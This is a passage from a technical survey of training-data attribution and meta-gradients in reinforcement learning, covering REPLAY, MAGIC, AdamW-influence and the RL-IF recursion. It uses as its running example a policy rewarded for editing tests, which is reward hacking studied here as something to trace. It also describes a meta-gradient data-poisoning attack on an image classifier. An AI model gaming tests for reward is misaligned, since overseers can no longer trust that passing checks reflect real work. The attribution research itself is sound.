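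The length of the window mattered most. The sampling correction seemed to help with shorter windows but made learning very slow with longer ones. Evolution strategies quickly found good settings, then moved away from them. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that none of the estimators is good enough for training complex meta-learners. They tested only a few simple problems and ran this one with three random seeds. They did not try Tang's linearized correction under that name, and their DiCE results come from the bandit with ten pulls per batch.

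### How errors build up over several updates

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) examines how the bias grows when a derivative passes through $K$ updates. (This group is different from the Liu, Tang and colleagues who developed RL-IF.) The paper measures the bias against an idealized learner that takes expected steps. This learner's path is not random, so there is no separate sampling correction, and the expected Hessian is the right one to use.

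They distinguish two errors. *Compositional bias* arises because the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. Even if each sampled step is correct on average, the gradient measured at the end is not. For a learning rate $\alpha$ and $N$ rollouts per update, they bound this bias by

$$C\,\big((1+\alpha c)^K-1\big)\,\frac{\sigma}{c\sqrt{N}},$$

where $c$ limits the curvature of the training objective, $\sigma$ measures the noise in a policy gradient, and $C$ limits how fast the final gradient changes with the parameters. For a few small steps, the bound is roughly proportional to $K$. Later it grows exponentially. With $\alpha c = 0.1$, the factor in large parentheses is 0.1 for one update, 1.6 for ten and 116 for fifty. (The abstract summarizes the dependence as $K\alpha^K$. For a small learning rate, that expression shrinks as updates are added, contrary to the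 bound itself.)

The other error is *Hessian bias*, which results from applying automatic differentiation to the ordinary REINFORCE loss. A derivative through $K$ updates contains a product of up to $K-1$ Hessian factors. If $\Delta_H$ is the largest bias in an estimated Hessian, the bound on the total bias contains

$$(1+\alpha c+\Delta_H)^{K-1}.$$

With one update and a setting such as the discount factor, this power is 1 and no Hessian is needed. A method can therefore look correct when tested on one update but fail on several. The bound shows how errors can multiply, but not how large they are. As written, the bound stays above zero when there are several updates, even if every estimate is exact.

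Liu, Feng and colleagues checked the theory on small problems where they could calculate exact derivatives. They replaced individual sampled quantities with exact ones and measured how well the resulting estimates correlated with the true meta-gradient. With the original MAML code, more samples brought the correlation close to 1 only if the Hessian was exact. With LVC, an exact Hessian and an exact first step helped about equally when there were few samples, and the remaining gap shrank as samples were added.

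In another test, the meta-gradient adjusted an artificial reward that the learner received during training. LVC and ordinary automatic differentiation performed similarly after one update. After five, the correlation was low for automatic differentiation but still relatively high for LVC. This is the closest of these tests to attribution, because the artificial reward affects the policy only through its updates.

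They also trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with DiCE. Learning failed with 128 samples for the inner update and succeeded with 1,024, although Foerster and colleagues had reported cooperation with batches of 64. Reusing older rollouts, weighted by importance ratios, improved the results. On Atari games, they tuned the discount factor and a related setting by differentiating through three updates. Replacing the Hessian estimate with LVC substantially improved the scores.

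In a reply to an early version of Vuorio and colleagues' paper, Liu, Feng and colleagues accept that the full sampling correction is unbiased for a learner that takes sampled steps, but they defend the expected-step version because it has lower variance and has performed better in practice. The two groups disagree partly about which learner to differentiate and partly about whether an unbiased but noisy derivative is worth having. Both groups' experiments are far shorter than RL-IF's toxicity run, which takes 9,600 optimizer steps, and a bound that grows exponentially gives no useful guarantee over that many steps.

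### Chains of updates by several learners

When several agents learn together, one agent's policy also affects what the others learn. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the 2017 derivation to this case under the name Meta-MAPG. Their theorem multiplies the final return by three groups of scores: those of the agent's starting policy, those of its own later policies, and those of the other agents' later policies. The last group is new and accounts for how the agent's early actions enter the others' training data and change their updates. In a simple zero-sum game, an agent trained without this group got worse as meta-training went on, while one trained with it learned to win. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware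 Basin Entry*, reused the theorem to steer agents toward cooperation. In Stag Hunt, a game in which two players gain most by cooperating but risk a loss if only one does, the share of starting points that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the success rate rose from 8% to 37%. The scores of the other agents' policies produced nearly all of the gain in both games. Results with neural networks were fragile, and the highest average in one cooking game depended on a single run. The proof assumes that the variance of the estimator stays bounded as the chain of updates gets longer. Shcherbinin and colleagues note that discounting later rewards does not guarantee this, because it applies to time within an episode, not to the number of updates.

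## 2025 to 2026: exact unrolling of longer training runs

Storing the parameters from every training step had limited exact unrolling to small networks. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) recomputed most of those parameters instead of storing them, and differentiated exactly through the training of models with up to two billion parameters. Other researchers then used the algorithm for attribution and found when the attribution scores stop predicting the results of retraining.

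### Recomputing the training states

Let $s_t$ be the optimizer's state at step $t$, meaning the parameters and anything else that the optimizer carries from one step to the next. A step computes $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)$, where $z$ stands for the settings of interest, such as the weights of the training examples. If $f$ is the attribution target and $u_t$ the adjoint vector, written as a row, the chain rule gives

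$$u_t = u_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \frac{df}{dz} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}.$$

For plain SGD, $\partial h_t/\partial s_t$ is the factor $I-\eta_t H_t$ from SGD-influence. The general form works for any optimizer whose steps a program can differentiate.

The backward pass uses the states in reverse order, one at a time. If training is deterministic, a program can delete a state and recompute it later by rerunning training from an earlier one. Saving every second state, for example, halves the storage and adds half a training run of computation. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, applies this idea recursively. It divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, saving $k$ evenly spaced states, and keeps subdividing the last part until it holds $k$ consecutive states.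 After differentiating through those steps, it deletes their states and moves to the preceding segment.

For a training run of $T$ steps, REPLAY stores at most about $k\log_k T$ states at once and takes as many forward steps as $1+\log_k T$ training runs. With the Adam optimizer, a state holds three numbers per parameter, the parameter itself and two running averages, so each state of a billion-parameter model takes 12 GB at four bytes per number.

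| | States stored | Storage | Forward steps, in training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state saved | 10,000 | 120 TB | 1 |
| REPLAY, $k=100$ | 200 | 2.4 TB | 3 |
| REPLAY, $k=10$ | 40 | 0.48 TB | 5 |
| REPLAY, $k=2$ | 27 | 0.32 TB | 14 |

Each backward step differentiates through a gradient computation, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues also had to use 32-bit arithmetic, and they could not use the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training, because no such software existed for second derivatives.

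An older approach stores no states and runs the optimizer in reverse. Engstrom and colleagues rejected it because even plain SGD is not reversible and rounding errors cause problems in practice.

### When the derivative predicts a real change

For standard training setups, the exact meta-gradients were often infinite, and in general they did not help to improve the settings. Engstrom and colleagues trace this to the training process itself: a tiny change in the settings can change the derivative completely. They call a training process *metasmooth* if its derivative changes slowly with the settings. To measure this, they train three times, moving the settings by the same small amount $h$ in a direction $v$ each time, and compare the two slopes:

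$$S = \left|\frac{f(z+2hv)-f(z+hv)}{h} - \frac{f(z+hv)-f(z)}{h}\right|\cdot\frac{1}{h}.$$

The measure does not use a meta-gradient, so errors in the differentiation code cannot affect it. But its values depend on the choice of target, and a value such as 200 is hard to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the trained parameters. Each parameter is scored on whether it moved in the same direction both times, and the scores are averaged with more weight on parameters that moved further. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means every parameter kept its direction.

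They applied this version to a small image classifier, ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10, with the pixels of 1,000 training images as the settings. Standard setups were not metasmooth. Widening the layers, normalizing signals before each activation function instead of after it, and scaling down the network's output all made them smoother. The smoothest setups were nearly as accurate as the best ones. Meta-gradients were also more effective at changing the validation loss in setups where the measure was higher.

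A data poisoning experiment shows that these derivatives can predict large changes. Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images by following the meta-gradient of the validation loss, which reduced test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack reduced it by less than one percentage point. Training a standard, non-metasmooth network on the same altered images also reduced its accuracy, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

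Metasmoothness is harder to require for attribution, because an auditor has to explain a run that has already happened, while a developer can choose a smoother setup before training. Among other changes, Engstrom and colleagues replaced max pooling, which passes on the largest of several signals, with averaging. The maximum has a kink wherever a different signal becomes the largest, much like the kink in PPO's clipped objective.

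### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses REPLAY with the weights of the training examples as the settings. They tested it by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same starting parameters and data order.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. These methods were TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and influence functions with the EK-FAC approximation. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS does not measure, while theirs had the wrong order of magnitude.

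The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the rival methods estimate an average over random seeds and the test used one seed. For the Gemma result, Ilyas and Engstrom used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the unrolled run did not train the model's two billion original parameters.

MAGIC's first-order predictions became less accurate as the removed share rose from 1% to 20%.

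Scoring the data for one target with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10 this took 15 minutes on one GPU, and competing methods were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each target, whereas the compute for the other methods hardly grows with the number of targets.

Ilyas and Engstrom found that when a setup was not metasmooth, they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The data used in those first steps then gets no scores. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a pretrained model, so it may already have this advantage.

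### Many targets from a few backward passes

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the cost of scoring many targets. Put the scores in a matrix $Y$ with one row per target and one column per training example. By the chain rule,

$$Y = V^\top J,$$

where each column of $V$ is the gradient of one target with respect to the final parameters, and $J$ is the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the example weights. MAGIC starts its backward pass from one column of $V$ and gets one row of $Y$. The pass is linear, so starting it from a weighted sum of columns gives the same weighted sum of rows.

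With a budget of 50 passes for 500 targets, Chen and colleagues measure 50 such sums and estimate each row by projecting it onto the space those sums span. The projection requires the dot product of each unknown row with each measured sum. They carry each measured sum forward through training in a single pass, which gives its dot products for all targets. Every backward pass therefore also needs a forward pass, which the stated budget does not include.

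The best choice of sums depends on the goal. Chen and colleagues designed MAGE to reconstruct the whole matrix, while SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS on the average target. These goals conflict because some targets are far more sensitive to the training data than others. On CIFAR-10, row lengths differed by up to 8.6 orders of magnitude. With 1,000 targets and 500 backward passes, MAGE's error for the whole matrix was 0.45%, but its average error per target was 45%.

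The following LDS values are for 500 targets and 1% of the data removed.

| Backward passes | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Language model on short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50, random sums | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 50, SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Cutting the number of passes to a fifth lowers the LDS by about half. A researcher auditing a single behavior may not need this shortcut. The average probability of a test edit over 500 prompts is a single target, so one backward pass is enough.

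### Overflow in a full training run

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 and 152 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. They attributed the loss on held-out add-then-multiply problems to the training data, with a separate score for each block of 512 tokens.

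The 86M model trained for 30,518 steps. As the adjoint vector moved backward through them, its length grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.45%, the growth over 1,000 steps is

$$1.0045^{1000} \approx 89.$$

The result is sensitive to the rate, rising from 54 at 0.4% to 147 at 0.5%. Growth of 0.45% per step would reach a factor of about $5\times10^{18}$ over 9,600 steps, the length of Liu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, and about $10^{59}$ over the full 30,518 steps. The second figure exceeds the largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent, about $3.4\times10^{38}$. In the actual run, 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score. These should be the earliest blocks, since the pass runs backward. SOURCE's approximate Hessian rules out this kind of growth, but exact unrolling includes any negative curvature in the run.

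Lee and colleagues then clipped the adjoint vector, shortening it whenever its length exceeded a limit, and left training unchanged. All scores became finite, but they did not predict the results of retraining. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only 12 retrained subsets per seed, this test can rule out an LDS near 0.9 but cannot distinguish a modest correlation from none. Clipping also shrinks the scores of early blocks relative to those of late ones, so the scores are no longer derivatives of the target.

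The Adam optimizer can also produce infinite values because it divides by a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. Even a short stretch of training gave non-finite scores until Lee and colleagues added a constant of $10^{-6}$ under the root. When they tried larger constants of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ to stabilize the full run, the model learned no arithmetic.

### Short windows of training

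MAGIC worked much better on short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint of the 152M model, trained for 100 more steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. They did this at four stages, from before the model could solve any held-out problems to when it could solve most of them. The median LDS was 0.99 at three of these stages and 0.86 at the one where the skill first appeared.

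With the 86M model and 256 blocks per step, the LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 steps. It fell to 0.28 at 200 steps and to −0.08 at 400. At a growth rate of 0.45% per step, the adjoint vector becomes only about six times longer over 400 steps. The scores became useless long before any number overflowed, so arithmetic with a larger range would not have helped.

Smaller batches also gave poor results, with an LDS of 0.08 at 64 blocks per step. But those runs took more steps, and Lee and colleagues did not run the window that would separate the effect of batch size from that of step count.

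The number of steps at which the method fails depends on the training setup. Chen and colleagues unrolled 2,000 steps of their image classifier and got an LDS of 0.91. Their network used average pooling and normalized signals before each activation, as Engstrom and colleagues recommend. A developer therefore has to check the safe length of a window by retraining.

Lee and colleagues compared MAGIC with a score that takes much less compute, the dot product between a block's gradient and the target's gradient at the start of the window. On the same retrained models, the dot product had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, while MAGIC's was between 0.57 and 0.99. Following the later updates was therefore necessary even over short windows. SOURCE exceeded the compute budget, so it is not known whether a form of unrolling that takes less compute would have been enough.

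A block's score also applies only to the run that produced it. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks were almost uncorrelated across runs (−0.01 to 0.09). But the types of data with the most extreme scores stayed the same. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When they deleted all worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of random data. A developer planning a new run can therefore learn more from the types of data that score highly than from individual examples.

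### Three sources of error

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divide the errors of unrolling methods into three kinds:

- *Config-level* errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, for example a different optimizer or learning-rate schedule.
- *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations, such as treating each update as linear in the shift.
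- *System-level* errors come from rounding and from GPUs that give slightly different results each time. Deng and colleagues found these to be small.

The largest config-level error was the choice of optimizer. SGD-influence and the data value embeddings of Wang and colleagues assume plain SGD, but most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam. Leaving out weight decay and a correction for the first few steps, AdamW computes

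$$
\begin{aligned}
m_t &= \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \\
v_t &= \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \\
\theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},
\end{aligned}
$$

where $g_t$ is the batch gradient and the operations apply to each parameter separately. Removing an example changes $g_t$ and therefore both running averages, which continue to influence the updates after the example is gone. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, half of a change to $v$ remains after about 690 steps. $v$ also depends on the square of the gradient, so the effect of an example depends on the rest of its batch.

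Deng and colleagues' *AdamW-influence* tracks how removing a training example shifts the parameters and both averages together, which needs three times the memory and computation of the SGD version. Deng and colleagues tested it by removing single examples from single updates, retraining with everything else unchanged, and measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. They continued pretraining GPT-2 on encyclopedia articles and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instructions.

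| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the optimizer improved the correlation by 74% to 102% in these runs. The results for Llama were still weak at the two higher learning rates, although that run had only 64 steps. AdamW-influence only approximates the unrolling, because it builds the Hessian from products of gradients and, for the language models, kept only random subsets of the parameters. MAGIC includes Adam's averages in the state $s_t$, so it avoids both the optimizer mismatch and these approximations.

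### How the error grows

On small networks trained on MNIST, the error in the predicted parameter change grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the linear approximation, but their measurement also includes the error from the approximate Hessian.

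They derived an estimate of the error that requires no retraining. If $\delta_t$ is the predicted shift in the parameters at step $t$, the error that this step adds to parameter $i$ is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}} + \frac{(H_t\delta_t)_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right).$$

Later steps carry this error forward along with the shift. Across the training examples, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error.

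Both terms contain the square of the shift. If the shift grows 89-fold over 1,000 steps, as the adjoint vector did in Lee and colleagues' run, the error added at each step grows about 7,900-fold, other things being equal. The linear prediction grows only 89-fold. This can explain why the predictions failed at sizes a computer could still represent easily.

The same trade-off appears when a developer uses the scores to select data during training. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate by its predicted effect $K$ steps later. A larger $K$ includes more of the consequences but accumulates more error. The best $K$ they tried was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$.

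### What carries over to reinforcement learning

REPLAY's memory scheme does not depend on the type of loss, so it can work for PPO if the training program saves the rollouts. The program must also save the probability the sampling policy assigned to each action, because the importance ratio uses it. It can then repeat the optimizer steps without generating text. If a second network estimates the baseline, its parameters belong in the state too, because a changed baseline changes later advantages.

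The lesson about optimizers also applies to on-policy runs with Adam, because they keep the same running averages. So a rewarded test edit can affect the size of parameter updates hundreds of steps later, even if the model never edits a test again.

Errors would also grow in reinforcement learning, but the rate may differ. Lee and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model and uses a small learning rate, often with a KL penalty that limits how far the model changes. These differences might slow the growth, but 9,600 steps is 24 times as long as the window in which their scores became useless.

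The assumption that the data stays the same does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Applied to saved rollouts, MAGIC would give the optimization effect exactly but omit the sampling effect, although importance ratios with fixed denominators can restore part of it, as in the two-armed bandit. Retraining on the saved rollouts would not reveal the omission, because it omits the same effect. A score could reach an LDS of 0.99 in such a test and still be badly wrong about a run that collects its own data. Deng and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work.

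In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used MAGIC in a setting closer to on-policy training, because the current policy influences which data is collected next. They trained robots to imitate human demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes tasks, operators demonstrate them by remote control, and MAGIC estimates how much each demonstration helps on a small set of examples from the place where the robot will work. The operators then record more demonstrations of the task with the highest average estimate, and the cycle repeats with a newly trained policy.

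Dass and colleagues recompute the scores after every batch, because further demonstrations of a useful task may add less and less. But each score treats the demonstrations collected so far as fixed, so it omits the effect a demonstration has by changing which task the operators record next. The policy also never generates its own training data, so GUILD does not test MAGIC on rollouts.

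## October 2026: one recursion for both effects in PPO training

Exact unrolling could track the optimization effect through long runs, but attribution researchers still had no way to track the sampling effect. In May 2025, Hu and colleagues had argued against trying. They wrote that retraining without each rollout takes too much computation and that influence functions require a fixed dataset. Methods that trace training step by step leave out the different data that a changed policy would collect, and the resulting error might grow exponentially over rounds. They saw no direct way to account for this missing effect with gradients, so they limited attribution to a single round, in which the policy has already collected its rollouts.

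Hu and colleagues' method scores single records. A *record* is one action from a rollout, stored with its state, its advantage estimate and the probability that the sampling policy gave it. The score is the dot product from TracIn, summed over the steps in that round that use the record. The target can be the log-probability of a chosen action or a stand-in for return. Hu and colleagues concede that this score has no clear counterfactual meaning and call tracking effects across rounds an open problem.

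Other researchers also limited their analysis to individual rounds. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar score to PPO training of language models and keeps only the episodes whose gradients agree with those of human-preferred answers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that attribution could identify the training steps in which a model learned a behavior, but not the rollouts responsible within those steps.

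Rege gives a way to judge how much a local method misses. The altered policy samples its own rollouts for $L$ rounds after the removal. In later rounds, rollouts are drawn as the original learner would have drawn them after the same history, while the altered learner keeps training on them. Setting $L=0$ gives the optimization effect alone, and setting $L$ to the number of remaining rounds gives the full effect. For any $L$ in between, the error is exactly the sum of the sampling effects from the later rounds. Rege interprets the method of Hu and colleagues as a proxy for a small $L$ with a nearby checkpoint as its target.

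Whether a small $L$ is enough depends on how fast a shift in the parameters fades. In Rege's bound, each later round contributes the product of three factors: the size of the shift by then, the sensitivity of sampling to the parameters, and the spread in final outcomes. If the shift shrinks by 10% per round and the other factors stay constant, the rounds after the twentieth contribute 12% of the total over a long run. If the shift grows, as it does while a rewarded behavior spreads, later rounds contribute more than earlier ones and no short window is enough.

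### Removing one record from one minibatch

*RL-IF* appeared in October 2026 and covers many rounds. It shares four authors with the earlier *A Snapshot of Influence*, which had eight. According to Rege, a workshop paper by members of the same group had already followed influence across rounds, but kept the later rollouts fixed.

Let $\theta_{t,0}$ be the parameters at the start of round $t$. The policy with these parameters collects the rollouts $D_t$, and the learner then takes $M$ steps on minibatches of size $b$:

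$$\theta_{t,j} = \theta_{t,j-1} - \eta_t\,\bar g_{t,j}.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\bar g_{t,j}$ is the average of the gradients $\nabla\ell(\theta_{t,j-1},x)$ over the minibatch $D_{t,j}$, with $\ell$ as the PPO loss for one record $x$. The parameters after the last step of a round, $\theta_{t,M}$, are the starting parameters of the next. Liu and colleagues remove one occurrence of a record $z^\star$ from step $l$ of round $k$ and let everything afterwards change, including the later rollouts. With $\tilde\theta$ for the altered run, the leave-one-out effect is

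$$f(\tilde\theta_{T,M}) - f(\theta_{T,M}).$$

Return would be a natural target $f$, but measuring it takes new rollouts for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues adapt the stand-in that Hu and colleagues had designed. They collect one set of rollouts with the final policy, estimate the advantages $\hat A_{\text{ref}}$, hold both fixed, and use

$$f(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

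If the advantages are exact, the gradient of this function at the final policy is minus the gradient of expected return. The leave-one-out effect therefore equals the return lost by removing the record, up to an error proportional to the square of the parameter change. A negative value means the policy would have done better without the record. The local method uses the policy at the start of the round as the reference, but this method uses the final policy because the question is about the end of training.

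### Two routes through each later update

To derive the estimator, which shares the name RL-IF, Liu and colleagues write each later step as a function of two sets of parameters. The parameters being updated are $\vartheta$, and those that sampled the rollouts are $\beta$:

$$F_{t,j}(\vartheta,\beta) = \vartheta - \eta_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t(\cdot\mid\beta)}\big[\nabla\ell(\vartheta,x)\big].$$

$P_t(x\mid\beta)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\beta$ produces record $x$. In the actual run, $\vartheta$ is $\theta_{t,j-1}$ and $\beta$ is $\theta_{t,0}$. Both shift when an earlier record loses some of its weight. Let $\Delta_{t,j}$ be the shift in $\theta_{t,j}$ per unit of removed weight. By the chain rule, it is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\vartheta$ times the shift in $\vartheta$, plus the derivative with respect to $\beta$ times the shift in $\beta$:

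$$\Delta_{t,j} = \underbrace{A_{t,j}\,\Delta_{t,j-1}}_{\text{optimization effect}} + \underbrace{B_{t,j}\,\Delta_{t,0}}_{\text{sampling effect}}.$$

The derivative with respect to $\vartheta$ is the matrix from SGD-influence,

$$A_{t,j} = I - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x\in D_{t,j}}\nabla^2\ell(\theta_{t,j-1},x).$$

For the derivative with respect to $\beta$, Liu and colleagues apply the score-function identity with each record's gradient in the role of the averaged quantity, and estimate the average from the minibatch:

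$$B_{t,j} = -\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x\in D_{t,j}}\nabla\ell(\theta_{t,j-1},x)\;\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_{t,0})^\top .$$

The recursion starts from the parameter change caused by removing $z^\star$ from the update, $\Delta_{k,l} = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta_{k,l-1},z^\star)$. For the rest of round $k$, only $A$ applies, because the policy collected that round's rollouts before the removal. Both matrices apply from round $k+1$ on.

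In the test-editing case, removing a rewarded edit shifts the parameters so that edits become less likely. $A$ describes how training on the same later attempts would update these shifted parameters. $B$ describes how the average update changes because the shifted policy makes fewer edits in the next round.

Combining the $M$ steps of a round gives one matrix that carries a shift from the start of the round to its end:

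$$C_t = A_{t,M}\cdots A_{t,1} + \sum_{q=1}^{M} A_{t,M}\cdots A_{t,q+1}\,B_{t,q}.$$

Each term in the sum is the effect of changed sampling on step $q$, carried forward through the remaining steps of the round. Without the sum, the product contains only the optimization effect. Liu and colleagues use the name RL-IF-opt for the estimator without $B$ and RL-IF-full for the complete one. Replacing every $A$ with the identity and stopping at the end of the round gives the local score of Hu and colleagues, up to its target and scaling.

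The exact score $\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_{t,0})$ has a part for the action and a part for how often the policy reaches the state. The second part is hard to compute, so in practice Liu and colleagues use only the score of the record's action, $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

### One backward pass with two vectors

As with SGD-influence, a single backward pass scores every record for one target. The sampling effect adds one complication. A shift at the start of a round affects all $M$ steps of that round through the rollouts, so the pass has to collect these contributions and apply them when it reaches the start of the round. It therefore carries the adjoint vector $u$ and a second vector $q$:

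1. Begin with $u = \nabla f(\theta_{T,M})$.
2. On entering a round from its end, set $q$ to zero.
3. At each step of the round, from last to first, add $B_{t,j}^\top u$ to $q$ and then replace $u$ by $A_{t,j}u$.
4. At the start of the round, replace $u$ by $u+q$ and move to the preceding round.

The score of a record in step $j$ is $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t,j-1},x)$, where $u$ is the value just before the pass goes through that step. The score does not include the $q$ of the record's own round, because a record cannot change rollouts that the policy has already collected.

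Multiplying by $A$ takes one Hessian-vector product. Multiplying by $B^\top$ takes a dot product for each record, then one gradient of a weighted sum of log-probabilities. The sampling correction adds computation comparable to a few gradients per step and requires no new rollouts. For their language model, Liu and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton approximation, which removes the Hessian-vector products. The derivation assumes plain SGD, which they name as a limitation because they used Adam in several experiments.

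### The sampling matrix is the linearized estimator

In the backward pass, the sampling matrix acts on the adjoint vector as

$$B^\top u = \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\big(u\cdot g_x\big)\,\nabla\log P(x), \qquad g_x = -\nabla\ell(x).$$

The vector $g_x$ is the record's contribution to the update. If $u$ is the gradient of the final return and $x$ is a whole rollout, this is term for term the linearized score-function estimator that Tang had proposed for meta-reinforcement learning. Attribution by unrolling and meta-gradients both use this matrix, although Liu and colleagues cite none of the meta-gradient papers.

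Liu and colleagues derived the estimator differently from Tang, who began with the unbiased correction and dropped the terms that mostly add noise. They began with a learner that takes the average step, for which no such terms exist, and then estimated the average from a minibatch. The estimator has the properties that Tang proved, a bias of at most order $1/\sqrt N$ and a variance of order $1/N$ for a batch of $N$ rollouts.

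These rates hold for a single update on independent rollouts, and PPO meets neither condition. On the simulated robot Ant, the 4,096 records in a round come from only eight parallel simulations, so the number of independent samples is much smaller. PPO also uses each record several times, so from the second pass over the buffer on, the parameters already depend on the record whose gradient enters $B$. Neither derivation covers this dependence.

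### How strong the guarantees are

Liu and colleagues prove two bounds. One limits the error from treating the removal as a tiny change. If the policy's total movement is small enough, the error in the predicted parameter change is at most a constant divided by $M^2b^2$. The bound on the removal's effect shrinks more slowly, as $1/(Mb)$, so the guarantee improves with larger minibatches and more steps. But the constant includes a factor of $4e^6$, about 1,600, and the proof ignores minibatch noise.

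The other bound concerns the gap between the full and the optimization-only versions. It assumes that the step size in round $t$ is $\eta_0/(M(t-k))$, so that it falls as one over the number of rounds since the removal. Let $G$ limit the size of the gradients, $\Lambda$ the curvature of the loss, and $\lambda$ the average squared size of the scores, and let $\eta_0\Lambda$ be less than 1. Then after $H$ rounds

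$$\Big\|\prod_t C_t-\prod_t A_t\Big\| \;\le\; \big(e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1\big)\prod_t\|A_t\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{\lambda}\;\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For small $\alpha$, the factor in parentheses is about $\alpha(1+\log H)$. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sampling effect is a controlled perturbation even over long horizons.

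The growth is slow because the step sizes fall. Over 100 rounds, the steps add up to only about five rounds at the initial rate. Liu and colleagues, however, list a single learning rate for each task. Their proof also contains a general form of the bound that doesn't assume the schedule. With constant steps, the factor in that bound becomes $(1+\rho)^H-1$, where $\rho$ is the relative gap added per round. The table compares falling and constant steps for the same gap in the first round.

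| Rounds after the removal | Falling steps, $\alpha=0.01$ | Falling steps, $\alpha=0.1$ | Constant steps, $\rho=0.01$ | Constant steps, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 14,000 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 19 | $3\times10^{12}$ |

A factor of 0.06 would justify dropping the sampling matrix, but 0.75 would not. With constant steps, the bound soon allows a sampling effect larger than the optimization effect, though the actual sampling effect may not be large.

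The condition $\eta_0\Lambda<1$ fails in the Ant experiment. In the first round after the removal, $\eta_0$ equals the learning rate times the number of steps. Liu and colleagues measured a top curvature of about 2,400 on Ant and used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, so the condition allows at most four steps per round. But they passed over the buffer 20 times, which takes at least 20 steps. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, with a curvature of 65, the condition allows 153 steps.

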